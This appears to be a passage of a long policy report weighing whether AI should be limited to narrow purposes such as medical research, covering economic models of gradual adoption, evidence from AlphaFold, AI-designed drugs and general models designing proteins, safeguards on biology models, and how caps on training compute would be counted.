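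This is good evidence that many applications don't need scale, but weaker evidence about AI in general, because most of the examples have a fixed kind of input and a correct answer. Scores can also level off because a benchmark has run out of hard questions. General models have made some of their most striking gains in open-ended work such as programming and mathematics, which these comparisons barely cover. Varoquaux and colleagues acknowledge that scale is sometimes useful but complain that researchers focus on it too much. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) similarly concludes from their work that scaling should be neither the default nor opposed everywhere.

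### Differential technological development

Bostrom proposed a related idea, differential technological development, in a 2002 paper on existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or permanent collapse. He doubted that anyone could block a commercially valuable technology forever, but he thought people could influence the order in which technologies arrive. He argued that they should delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies, so that vaccines and sensors, for instance, come before new biological weapons.

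Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Technology Development*, turned the idea into a principle for governments and research funders. They distinguish technologies that make a risky technology safer, technologies that defend against its harms, and substitutes that provide similar benefits at lower risk. Governments have for years promoted renewable energy as a substitute for fossil fuels. In AI, better interpretability would make models safer, automatic repair of software flaws would defend against attacks, and a narrow protein model might substitute for a general system.

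A purpose restriction selects uses of AI by how much people value them. Differential technological development can lead to different choices because it ranks technologies by their effect on danger. Bostrom's principle might justify delaying a model that designs viruses, even one for vaccine research, until better defenses existed. A program that repairs security flaws in banking software would be a high priority under his principle but wouldn't appear on a list of medical uses. Differential development also doesn't require a ban, since a funder can get protective technology developed sooner by paying for it first.

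### An economic model of gradual adoption

The economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask when society should hold back a technology that could raise growth but might prove harmful. In their model, every sector of the economy starts with an old, safe technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster but may be dangerous. If it is dangerous, a "disaster" eventually reveals this and damages every sector then using it, and some of those sectors can't switch back. The damage grows with the technology's quality, because they assume more capable AI does more harm when people misuse it.

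Waiting is valuable because it brings information. Each year without a disaster makes the danger less likely, so a planner should admit the safest sectors first and the others later. Where the new technology suits all sectors equally well, a sector should switch when

N − O > p × a × k × [O/(r − g) + (d − 1) × N/(r − h)]

N and O are what the sector would produce this year with the new and old technologies, and h and g are the rates at which those outputs grow. The current probability that the new technology is dangerous is p. If it is dangerous, a is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives, and k is the chance that the sector is then stuck with the technology. The damage is d times N, and r is the rate at which people discount the future. The left side is this year's gain from switching. The right side is the yearly chance of getting stuck multiplied by the loss, which is all the future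 output of the old technology plus all future damage in excess of what the new technology produces.

Acemoglu and Lensman start p, the probability that the new technology can cause a disaster, at 20%. This is double the 10% median for existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also include lesser misuses. They set the disaster rate at 5% a year, the chance that a sector can't return to the old technology after a disaster at one half, and the damage at one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, p falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and the old one at 2%, the safest sectors should adopt the new technology after about 18 years and the most dangerous after about 43.

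With the new technology's growth raised to 3.8%, the safest sectors should now switch after about 9 years, but the most dangerous should wait about 59. Faster growth increases the gain from switching, but it also increases the damage that would continue in a sector unable to switch back. For dangerous sectors, the added damage eventually outweighs the added gain.

Private companies switch to AI too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. They may also switch in the wrong order. A social media company might profit from AI disinformation that harms democracy, and so be first to adopt the technology when it should be last. A uniform tax on using AI would delay everyone but couldn't correct the order. Taxes set sector by sector could correct it if regulators knew the damages well enough. Otherwise, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a "regulatory sandbox," in which low-damage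 sectors may use AI freely and high-damage sectors must wait until a set date. Under their assumptions, they prove that some rule of this kind is always better than leaving companies alone.

The sandbox is the closest thing in economics to a purpose restriction, but it selects sectors mainly by how much harm mistakes could cause. Medicine would get early access if mistakes there were limited or reversible, regardless of how much people wanted cures. The restriction is also temporary, and it covers only use, because the technology in the model improves whether or not anyone adopts it. The model therefore does not support limits on development, and it leaves out accidents inside the companies that build AI.

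The timetable depends heavily on the model's inputs, which nobody knows well. If the damages are smaller than the technology's benefits, faster growth in the technology means the sectors involved should adopt it faster. Faster adoption may also be right if regulation can prevent misuse. The model requires the new technology to grow more slowly than the discount rate, 4% in the example, so it can't represent the explosive growth that some AI developers expect.

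The most disputable assumption is that society learns about the danger at the same speed however little it uses the technology. Gans (2024) considers the opposite case, where people discover harms only by using AI, and finds that this generally favors faster adoption, especially if adoption is reversible. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. In their model, the best protection against the worst case is a cap on how much a technology can scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as information arrives. This supports slowing AI rather than restricting its uses, since the cap doesn't depend on what the technology is used for.

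### Who decides what counts as a priority

Defenders of narrow AI differ on who should choose its purposes. Gebru admires Te Hiku Media for refusing to license its data to an American company. It refused because its work has to serve the Māori first, so in this case the community decides. Hassabis would ideally give scientists most of the influence. Aguirre would have governments set the limits and let the market largely choose among the permitted tools.

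Limiting AI to chosen purposes would also require a rule for choosing them. A rule based on value would put drug discovery near the top, although the same methods can help design poisons. Acemoglu and Lensman's rule, based on harm, might allow hospital billing software first, which hardly anyone considers a priority. Combining the two would require weighing the chance of a cure against the chance of a weapon, and experts would disagree about both.

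Priority labels also tend to be overused. Early in the Second World War, American agencies gave so many military orders the top rating for scarce materials that the rating lost much of its meaning. The War Production Board then began allotting fixed quantities of steel, copper and aluminum. A government could allot compute to medicine, energy and education in the same way. This would make it clear that more for one means less for another, but the government would still have to decide how much each gets.

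A list of permitted uses also excludes any use that nobody has thought of yet. The EU's AI Act instead bans certain uses, puts extra duties on others and leaves most of the rest alone. Hao's own example illustrates the problem with a permitted list. Hassabis told Abram that AlphaGo, which beat a champion of the board game Go in 2016, was the signal that his company was ready to turn to scientific problems such as protein folding. A rule limiting AI to medical research in 2014 would probably have prohibited AlphaGo.

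Uncertainty about which uses are allowed could discourage even permitted work. Gans cites a finding that patents on medical implants fell by 35% when it seemed the law might make more companies liable for faulty ones. A company unsure whether regulators would count its product as medical might react similarly.

### Confining a general model to one use

A general model has no separate medical part that a developer could sell alone. The developer can train it to refuse non-medical requests, filter what users send, or serve only approved customers, but these measures leave the model's other abilities in place. They work best while the developer runs the model on its own computers. Keep The Future Human notes that users can usually remove the safeguards once the developer publishes the parameters.

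Removing knowledge is harder to undo. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered texts about dangerous biology out of a model's training data. The model resisted 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the knowledge, and its other abilities showed no decline. But it could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in a request. Leaving out one subject is much easier than leaving out everything except medicine, because medical research draws on statistics, chemistry, programming and ordinary language.

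A developer could instead use a general model to train a small one for a single task. The small model would be truly narrow, but the general one would still exist, so this addresses concerns about how AI is used more than concerns about what companies build.

### Whether a tool stays a tool

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued that competition would push developers from tools toward agents, which act on their own. A person has to read a tool's advice and act on it, so a company that removes the person saves time and wages. Branwen also argued that agents learn better. A system that can choose its own experiments, look up missing information and decide how to use its computation will usually beat one that only answers questions.

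Events have largely gone his way. Hassabis told Abram that the field was entering an "agentic era," with systems that complete whole tasks alone. Even Hassabis's medical example contains a loop. Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that grew out of AlphaFold, wants software to repeatedly design a compound, predict how it binds to the target and to other proteins, and revise it, with laboratory tests only at the end. But the loop runs in simulation, so a bad choice wastes some computing time and hurts nobody.

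Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that many AI services, each limited to a specific task, could together provide everything people want from a superintelligent agent. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. In *Keep The Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre would permit some autonomy if developers could give a numerical guarantee that a system will stay within its limits, as engineers do when they calculate how often a part will fail. He acknowledges that formal proofs of this kind currently work only for quite short programs and simple properties.

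These replies show that useful tools are possible, which Branwen could accept, since his argument is about incentives. That argument is a strong one against relying on companies to stop at tools voluntarily. But a law could change the incentives, and Aguirre's proposal of strict liability for highly autonomous, general and intelligent systems is meant to do so. Keeping people involved would also be a large disadvantage in financial trading, where milliseconds matter, but a small one in drug development, which takes about ten years anyway.

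### A license for medical research only

Suppose a regulator licenses a general model "for medical research only." A cancer laboratory asks it for a program that estimates how long patients live after treatment and what shortens their lives. Phone companies use the same method, called survival analysis, to estimate how long customers stay and what makes them leave. The two programs could be identical except for their column names, so an inspector can't enforce the license by reading code.

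Blocking all code would solve that problem but make the model much less useful to the laboratory. The regulator would probably end up licensing customers, such as universities, hospitals and drug companies. That would keep out an honest retailer, and it would still be hard to decide who qualifies within each licensed organization. A drug company's trial statisticians would qualify, but its advertising department presumably wouldn't, and a hospital's scheduling office would be a borderline case. A laboratory might also publish its program, which the phone company could then download.

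The biggest difficulty is the developer. It could use the model to write the code for training a better medical model, and since better reasoning helps with medicine, almost any improvement would count as medical research. The license would then allow AI to speed up AI development, which is Amodei's main reason for wanting a slowdown. The regulator could sensibly exclude AI development from the definition of medical research, but the safety benefit would then come from that exclusion, which a regulator could impose without restricting anyone else's use of the model.

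The license would also create a funding problem. If medical researchers provided 5% of the developer's income and its costs stayed the same, it would have to charge them 20 times as much or find a subsidy. Running the model for fewer customers would cut some costs, but not the cost of training it. The license would therefore suit someone who wants AI to use less electricity or replace fewer workers, but it would do much less for someone who fears what the model can do, because its capabilities would not change.

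### Favoring priorities without a ban

Governments can help chosen uses without prohibiting the others.

| Measure | What chosen uses receive | What happens to other uses | What officials have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on other uses | Sole legal access | They stop or move out of sight | Whether each use qualifies |
| Tax by sector | A lower tax | They continue at a higher price | How much harm each sector could do |
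| Public compute | Free or cheap computing | They continue at their own expense | Which projects deserve computing time |
| Prize | Money for a result | They continue | Whether an entry met the target |

Public compute is the most developed of these alternatives in the United States. The National Science Foundation opened a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024 to give researchers access to computing, data and models. A federal task force had asked for $2.6 billion over six years for the full version, or about $430 million a year. Aguirre puts annual AI investment at hundreds of billions of dollars, so the full NAIRR would have cost less than 0.5% of that each year.

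The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, has a more definite list of priorities. The order directed the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers, federal scientific data and AI models, and to identify at least 20 challenges in fields such as biotechnology, nuclear energy and critical materials. Officials can choose badly here as well, but researchers in a field they overlook miss out on a subsidy and can look for money elsewhere. If the law allowed AI only for listed uses, researchers in an omitted field would have to stop their AI work.

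Prizes work when someone can state the goal precisely. The Vesuvius Challenge offered $700,000 for recovering passages from a carbonized Roman scroll, and three students used machine learning to win it in early 2024. Judges could check the letters against the scans, and the organizers didn't need to know which method would succeed. A prize for "better health" would be much harder to judge. Prizes therefore suit the well-defined tasks that Gebru wants AI to focus on.

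Scientists could change some of the incentives themselves. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* recommends comparing every large model with simpler ones and reporting its compute and energy use. It also says reviewers shouldn't demand experiments more expensive than those a researcher has already done. These practices would help small laboratories publish useful work without a large computing budget.

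None of these milder measures would stop a company from building a larger general model, and public programs may help companies do so. In December 2025 the Department of Energy signed agreements on the Genesis Mission with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Aguirre's Keep The Future Human proposes combining a ban on AGI with a national program of AI for science, run by the Department of Energy and the government's science and health agencies.

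## Whether medical research needs large general-purpose models

Aguirre's plan, like any other rule that gives medicine priority, assumes that medical research can keep advancing without ever-larger general-purpose models. AlphaFold, Hao's main example, supports this assumption for one problem in biology. But much of medicine looks quite different from that problem, and in 2025 and 2026 general-purpose models began to produce results that held up in laboratory tests.

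### How AlphaFold works

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it can stick to. Working out one shape by experiment often takes years. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024) cites an estimate that a typical protein could take about 10^300 shapes, far too many for a computer to try one by one.

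AlphaFold 2, the 2020 version, gets around this by using evolution. Given a protein's sequence, the program searches databases for related proteins in other species and lines them up. If two positions far apart on the chain tend to change together from one species to the next, they probably touch in the folded protein, since a change in one would spoil the fit unless the other changed too. A neural network uses these patterns to estimate the relative position of each pair of amino acids, and another part of the network places every amino acid in space. The program then feeds the result back in several times to refine it. It also gives each part of the structure a confidence score, so biologists can see where to be careful.

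Google DeepMind could train this network because experimenters had spent decades depositing about 170,000 structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. It could also prove that the network worked through CASP, a competition held every two years since 1994 in which teams predict structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published. In 2020, AlphaFold 2's typical error there was smaller than the width of an atom.

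Hassabis lists three features that make a problem suitable for AI: a huge number of possible combinations, a clear measure of success, and either plenty of data or an accurate simulator. Protein folding had the first two and plenty of clean data. According to an article in Transformer, a publication on AI policy, biologists also already had the tools to check AlphaFold's answers.

### Which medical problems resemble protein folding

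Reading medical images suits a narrow model because the task is always to get from a scan to a diagnosis, hospitals have large archives of old scans, and a biopsy can show whether a diagnosis was right. Few uses of AI in medicine have evidence as good as that from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 105,000 women, reported by Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025). Radiologists working with a narrow image-reading model found 29% more cancers, with 44% fewer readings, than radiologists following the usual practice of having two of them read each scan.

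The search for antibiotics also has a simple test, which is whether bacteria stop growing. For *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery* (2020), Jonathan Stokes and colleagues trained a small model on only 2,335 molecules that they had tested on the bacterium *E. coli*. The model then screened about 6,000 existing drugs and drug candidates and picked out halicin, originally a diabetes candidate, which cleared resistant infections in mice.

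Some diseases, such as sickle cell anemia and cystic fibrosis, come from a fault in a single molecule, but most of the diseases people fear as they age do not. Knowing the shape of every protein in the body would not explain why a tumor spreads. Transformer points out that "cancer" covers more than 200 diseases and that no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank exists for them. It also isn't obvious what a model should output, since the answer might be a pill or a treatment made from living cells.

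Working out a protein's function is hard even when its shape is known. Laboratories have confirmed functions for fewer than 0.1% of the more than 250 million sequences in the UniProt database, according to Arc Institute's *BioReason-Pro*. That could still be as many as 250,000 proteins, roughly the number of structures in the Protein Data Bank. But a shape is a set of coordinates, whereas a protein may have several functions, depending on the cell it is in, and biologists have recorded these functions unevenly.

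### How much compute biology models use

Training a model built like a language model takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens FLOP. In biology a token is usually one amino acid or one letter of DNA. The table's size-based estimates use this rule.

| Model | What it works on | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis | Such runs in 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (2020) | Protein structure | about 3 × 10^21 | Estimate from hardware | 33,000 |
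| ESM3, largest version (2024) | Protein sequence, structure and function | 1.07 × 10^24 | Developers' figure | 93 |
| Evo 2 (2025) | DNA from all domains of life | about 2.2 × 10^24 | Estimate from size | 46 |
| ESMC-6B (2026) | Protein sequence | around 10^23 | Very rough estimate from size | 1,000 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Language, code and much else | under 10^26 | Developer's statement | 1 or more |

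The AlphaFold estimate assumes 128 processor cores running for about 11 days at 40% of their maximum speed. *The DNA Whisperers* (2026) reports that Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA. ESMC-6B, from Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg's research organization Biohub, has six billion parameters. Latent Space's *Biohub's Protein World Model* mentions 6.8 billion proteins in connection with it. If each protein has about 250 amino acids, one training pass would take 6 × 10^22 FLOP, and a few passes would take two or three times that. The bound for Claude comes from Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and covers "most" models, so the largest may have used more.

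These figures broadly agree with *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, in which Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the growth of AI, catalogs 1,196 models released since September 2024. Where developers report training compute, it ranges from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. The largest training runs on biology alone use about a hundredth of the compute of frontier runs, so a compute cap set near the frontier would not affect them. Epoch AI thinks the quality and quantity of data limit these models more than compute does. Most of the models come from universities, and about one in five was built on another developer's model.

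In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that growth in compute has also slowed, to about 3.7-fold a year since 2021 for the top protein language models and about 2.2-fold a year since 2022 for specialized models like AlphaFold. The supply of protein structures grows far more slowly. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* put the growth of the Protein Data Bank at 6.5% a year.

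Scale matters in biology too. According to the same analysis, xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model from 2023, took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train and beat a smaller rival on most tests. ESM3 used more than 300 times as much compute as AlphaFold 2. Evo 2 is narrow only compared with a chatbot. Without further training for each task, it can predict which mutations cause disease, design genes and draft genomes as long as those of simple bacteria. Hao's description of AlphaFold as small and devoted to one problem fits AlphaFold 2 better than it does several of its successors.

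### A general model designs proteins

In 2023 David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington published RFdiffusion, a specialized model for designing proteins. Three years later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general models could do part of the same work by reasoning and writing code.

In OpenAI's main experiment, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to bind to five targets, a common early step toward a drug. The model proposed three-dimensional shapes, and specialized models then supplied amino acid sequences for them and chose the most promising candidates. 金融界's *OpenAI称GPT-6无需专用生物模型可设计蛋白质结构，但筛选仍依赖专用模型* (2026), from a Chinese financial news site, names Boltz-2 and ESMFold2 as two of the screening models. Onava, a protein company, made and tested 322 designs, and 35 of them (10.9%) bound to their targets.

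Every target had at least one success, but 18 of the 35 successes were for the inflammation protein IL-17A, according to the Japanese site oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026). VEGF-A had 8, PD-L1 had 5, IL-7Rα had 3 and TrkA had 1. *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, compares the overall rate with the 19% in RFdiffusion's original paper. The comparison is loose because the two laboratories may define binding differently. RFdiffusion's five targets also included PD-L1, IL-7Rα and TrkA, the three on which GPT-6.2 had the fewest successes, so OpenAI's result might well be worse on matching targets.

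GPT-6.2 did much better when it started from antibodies that already bound their targets. It rewrote the binding loops of six small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) still bound. It also redesigned fragments of five therapeutic antibodies, and 179 of the 272 new versions (66%) still bound.

OpenAI ran other tests only on computers. When the task was to build a protein around a fixed fragment, an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, and GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 fitted small molecules into proteins correctly about 93% of the time, compared with 50% for the specialized model DiffDock-L. Some of these scores may reflect memorized answers, and the models were weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, which is the task AlphaFold was designed for.

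RFdiffusion was also already three years old. In October 2026, researchers at the same university released an open-source design model that outperforms its predecessors, according to UW Medicine's *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design* (2026). A fair test would compare the best general model with the best specialized one. So far, OpenAI has shown that a model built for many unrelated tasks can match some older specialized tools. That is remarkable, but the model relied on newer specialized tools to turn a shape into a protein worth making.

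### AI systems that propose hypotheses

General models have a clearer advantage in deciding what to investigate, because that requires reading thousands of papers from different fields. *Towards an AI co-scientist*, by Juraj Gottweis and colleagues at Google (2025), describes a system that runs copies of the general model Gemini 2.0 in different roles. Some copies propose hypotheses, others criticize them, and the system ranks those that remain by comparing them in pairs.

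Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford, asked the AI co-scientist for ways to treat liver fibrosis, a scarring that can end in liver failure. It suggested three groups of proteins that affect which genes are active, and Peltz picked two other targets himself. His team tested existing drugs against all five in miniature livers grown from human cells. *AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Yuan Guan and colleagues, 2025) reports that drugs for two of the AI's three targets reduced scarring, while drugs for Peltz's two targets did not.

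In *Robin*, Ali Ghareeb and colleagues (2025) used Robin, a system from the nonprofit FutureHouse, to look for treatments for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping the cells behind the retina clear away debris and listed drugs that might do so. People ran the experiments, and Robin analyzed the data and suggested a second round, which identified ripasudil, a drug that doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

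Five targets in one laboratory are far too few to show that AI chooses better than an expert, and neither experiment involved a patient. But a model that only predicts protein shapes could not have made either proposal. Both systems ran on models from 2025 or earlier, much weaker than those of late 2026, and a laboratory could keep using these older models during a pause on new training. The experiments are therefore good evidence that generality is useful, but they do little to show that medicine needs larger models than it already has.

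OpenAI's tests are better evidence for continued growth. GPT-6.2 scored 0.57 at ranking mutations by their effect on a protein's stability, compared with 0.41 for the older GPT-5.6. The company's strongest internal model did best on most tasks.

### AI-designed drugs in clinical trials

A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, phase 2 tests for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 is meant to prove that it works in a larger group.

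Rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that often kills within five years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI software to choose the drug's target, an enzyme called TNIK, and then generate molecules that block it. The company had its candidate before ChatGPT existed, so it developed the drug with specialized software rather than a frontier chatbot.

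In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, Zuojun Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 71 patients in China either a placebo or the drug on one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. This phase 2a trial, a small, early version of phase 2, mainly tested safety. Side effects were somewhat more common on the drug, and some patients stopped taking it because of liver problems or diarrhea. The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 milliliters in the 18 patients who took 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20.3 milliliters in the 17 on placebo.

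This is encouraging, because lung capacity usually falls in this disease, but the groups were tiny. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from a gain of 10.9 to 185.9 milliliters on the drug and from a loss of 116.1 to a gain of 75.6 milliliters on placebo. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that it had treated the first patient in a phase 3 trial, which it calls the world's first for a drug developed using generative AI. Trials in this disease usually follow each patient for about a year, so a result is probably at least two years away.

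Whether rentosertib is the AI-discovered drug furthest along in development depends on what counts as AI. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug from the Japanese company Takeda, succeeded in phase 3 trials in 2025. Its designers relied heavily on physics simulations and also used machine learning. Transformer observed in 2026 that no drug labeled as AI-discovered had yet reached the market.

The best count of earlier results comes from Madura Jayatunga and colleagues' *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024). Of 24 AI-discovered molecules that had finished phase 1, 21 succeeded, a clearly better rate than the industry's usual 40 to 65%. Of 10 that had finished phase 2, 4 succeeded, which is about normal. Ten is a small number, and companies choose which molecules to call AI-discovered. Still, the pattern makes sense. AI seems to help chemists make molecules with good drug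 properties, a task with plenty of data and quick tests, but it hasn't yet been shown to pick better targets. General models such as the co-scientist might help with picking targets, but it will take years of trials to find out.

### What more intelligence cannot hurry

Much of the information that medicine needs does not exist yet. A researcher who wants to know why a tumor stopped responding to a drug can take a biopsy, but measuring what is inside a cell kills it, so the sample shows only a few cells at one moment. Old records are of limited help because laboratories kept many of them in paper notebooks or obsolete file formats and often left out details that now matter. The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe, quoted in Transformer, doubts that anyone can clean up and sort all of these records.

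Collecting new data is slow because researchers must wait for organisms to breed and age. Mice need weeks to breed, and a study of primate lifespan takes as long as the animals live. Robots already handle some simple laboratory tasks, but Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, says they still struggle with work that requires constant small adjustments by hand.

Trials are slow for a similar reason. To learn whether a cancer treatment keeps people in remission for five years, doctors have to wait five years. The scientist Ruxandra Teslo argues that raising a drug's chance of working doesn't shorten the process of proving that it works.

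Teslo is right about a fixed waiting period, but less so about trials that compare how long patients survive. Such a trial ends when enough patients have died to tell the two groups apart. With groups of equal size and the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), the required number is about

deaths = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln h)²

where h is the death rate on the new drug divided by the rate on the old treatment, and ln is the natural logarithm. A drug that cuts the death rate by a quarter (h = 0.75) needs about 380 deaths. One that halves it (h = 0.5) needs about 66. If AI led to much more effective drugs, some trials could be far smaller or end sooner, though researchers would still want more patients and more time to find rare side effects.

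Amodei expects such drugs and wants regulators to prepare for them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he calls for a faster route to approval for high-quality candidates and warns against "excessive skepticism." Teslo proposes making early human trials quicker and more numerous, which would also produce the human data that AI models lack. Her proposal is therefore the more useful of the two if Amodei is too optimistic about the drugs.

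People who expect a great deal from advanced AI can reasonably reply that a better model could choose more informative experiments, so that a laboratory needed fewer of them, and find patterns in old data that people missed. It could also reduce the share of drugs that fail in human trials. Only about one in ten drugs that enter these trials reaches patients. Doubling that share would halve the number of trials behind each approved drug, even if each trial took just as long.

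Better models might also help to validate earlier endpoints, which are results that a trial can measure sooner. A blood test that reliably predicts survival, for example, could replace years of waiting. Researchers have already validated an earlier endpoint without advanced AI. In 2024, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration voted 12 to 0 in favor of using traces of remaining cancer cells as an early endpoint for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. Researchers made the case by pooling patient records from many earlier trials.

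Transformer points out that validating a faster endpoint requires data from trials that ran at the old speed. A promising marker can also mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting to save lives, until a large trial found that more people died on two of the drugs than on placebo. Reasoning about heartbeats could not have safely replaced that trial. AI could get more out of existing records, but companies keep many of them private, and opening them is a legal and commercial problem.

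Because of these obstacles, slower AI development would set medicine back less than AI enthusiasts suppose, since doubling an AI system's speed does not halve the time to a cure. Reserving AI for medicine would also achieve less than supporters of that policy hope. For cancer or Alzheimer's disease, good data from a thousand more patients may help research more than a thousand extra chips would.

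### Misuse of biology models

A biology model built for medicine can still help someone design a pathogen, and narrow models often have fewer safeguards than chatbots. Epoch AI found documented safeguards in 95% of the frontier language models in its catalog but only 1.4% of the other biology models. Developers had published a risk assessment for 2.5% of all the models in the catalog.

Many of the others are harmless, so those percentages overstate the problem. A model that predicts how an antibody folds doesn't need the same controls as one that designs viruses. As a precaution, the developers of Evo 2 and the public version of ESM3 left certain data on viruses and other pathogens out of training. But users can often undo such precautions once a model's parameters are public. A policy that moved biological research from frontier chatbots to freely available narrow models could therefore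 weaken some safeguards while reducing other risks of general AI.

### Using the two together

Researchers increasingly combine narrow and general models. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes GPT-4b micro, which the company built by taking a scaled-down version of its general model GPT-4o and training it further, mostly on proteins. Retro, a longevity company, used it to redesign proteins that turn adult cells back into stem cells. In laboratory dishes, the redesigned proteins raised markers of this change more than 50-fold compared with the natural ones. This result is still far from a treatment, and OpenAI's chief executive is an investor in Retro. But the project shows that a useful medical model can be built from a general one without being large.

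Others connect separate models. According to Arc Institute, BioReason-Pro joins ESM3 to Qwen3, a general language model, to explain step by step why a protein probably has a certain function. A biologist can check the reasoning before paying for an experiment. *AMix-2* (2026) goes further by training one model on both text and protein sequences, which makes the model hard to classify.

Narrow models have the better record so far. A large randomized trial supports their use in breast cancer screening, and specialized software produced the drug rentosertib. Medicine has little need for a frontier model when the input is fixed, the data are plentiful and someone can check the answer. General models have mostly shown promise at an earlier stage of research, by suggesting what to study and connecting tools that don't otherwise work together, and the evidence for them comes from cells and test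 tubes.

In OpenAI's binding experiment, RFdiffusion could have supplied the shapes instead of GPT-6.2, perhaps with more successes. But without the specialized models, OpenAI would have had neither the sequences nor the shortlist that it sent to the laboratory. No result yet shows that medical research needs a general model larger than the ones it can already use, although the improvement from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 suggests that better ones would help. Freezing general models at their present level would deprive medicine of those future gains, whose size nobody knows, and a rule that allowed only narrow models would also take away tools that laboratories already use.

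## How a limit on training compute would work, and what it would miss

To hold general models at their present level, a government would need a limit that inspectors could check. Nearly every detailed proposal sets that limit in terms of training compute. European and Californian laws also measure training compute, but only to decide which developers have extra duties.

### Why compute is the usual handle

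Compute can be counted before a training run starts, and it depends on physical equipment. Aguirre points out that software crosses borders at almost no cost and that anyone can change it instantly, while AI chips are scarce, expensive and very hard to make. He compares large amounts of compute to enriched uranium.

Few companies supply these chips. ASML, a Dutch firm, makes all the machines that etch the most advanced ones. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces the vast majority of them, and Nvidia, AMD, Google and a few others design them. A government could trace most new AI chips to their owners if these companies cooperated.

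Compute has also been a fair guide to what a model can do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores from 38 tests to place 179 models on one scale of capability, where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Each tenfold increase in training compute adds roughly the same amount to a model's score, about 0.39 on their central estimate. The best models had been gaining 0.55 a year, so a tenfold increase was worth about eight months of progress.

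### Counting the operations

The standard estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its estimated training compute is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, a thousand H100s would need a little over three months to train the model. A regulator who multiplied by all 671 billion parameters would get an estimate 18 times too high, so regulators need to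 know how many parameters a model uses on each token as well as how many it has.

The count also depends on how precise the chips' numbers are. Chips can usually do twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with more precise 16-bit ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would count the raw total or its 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

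A developer could also train a huge model, use its answers to teach a small one, and report only the small one's compute. Aguirre would count every calculation that could have changed the final output, including those used to train the huge model and prepare the data. He would leave out trial models that people discarded.

### Two caps, a thousandfold apart

Aguirre proposed his two caps in March 2025. The first would prohibit any AI output that took more than 10^27 FLOP in total to produce, which was more than anyone had yet used to train a model. The second would limit how fast a system runs to 10^20 FLOP per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s working together. Developers would have to report the compute of any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second. Models at least a factor of ten below the caps would be exempt from the strict liability he wants for the most dangerous systems.

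Scher and his colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's figure. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that the code used only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Anyone could keep using an existing model, but further training would be limited to 10^23 FLOP.

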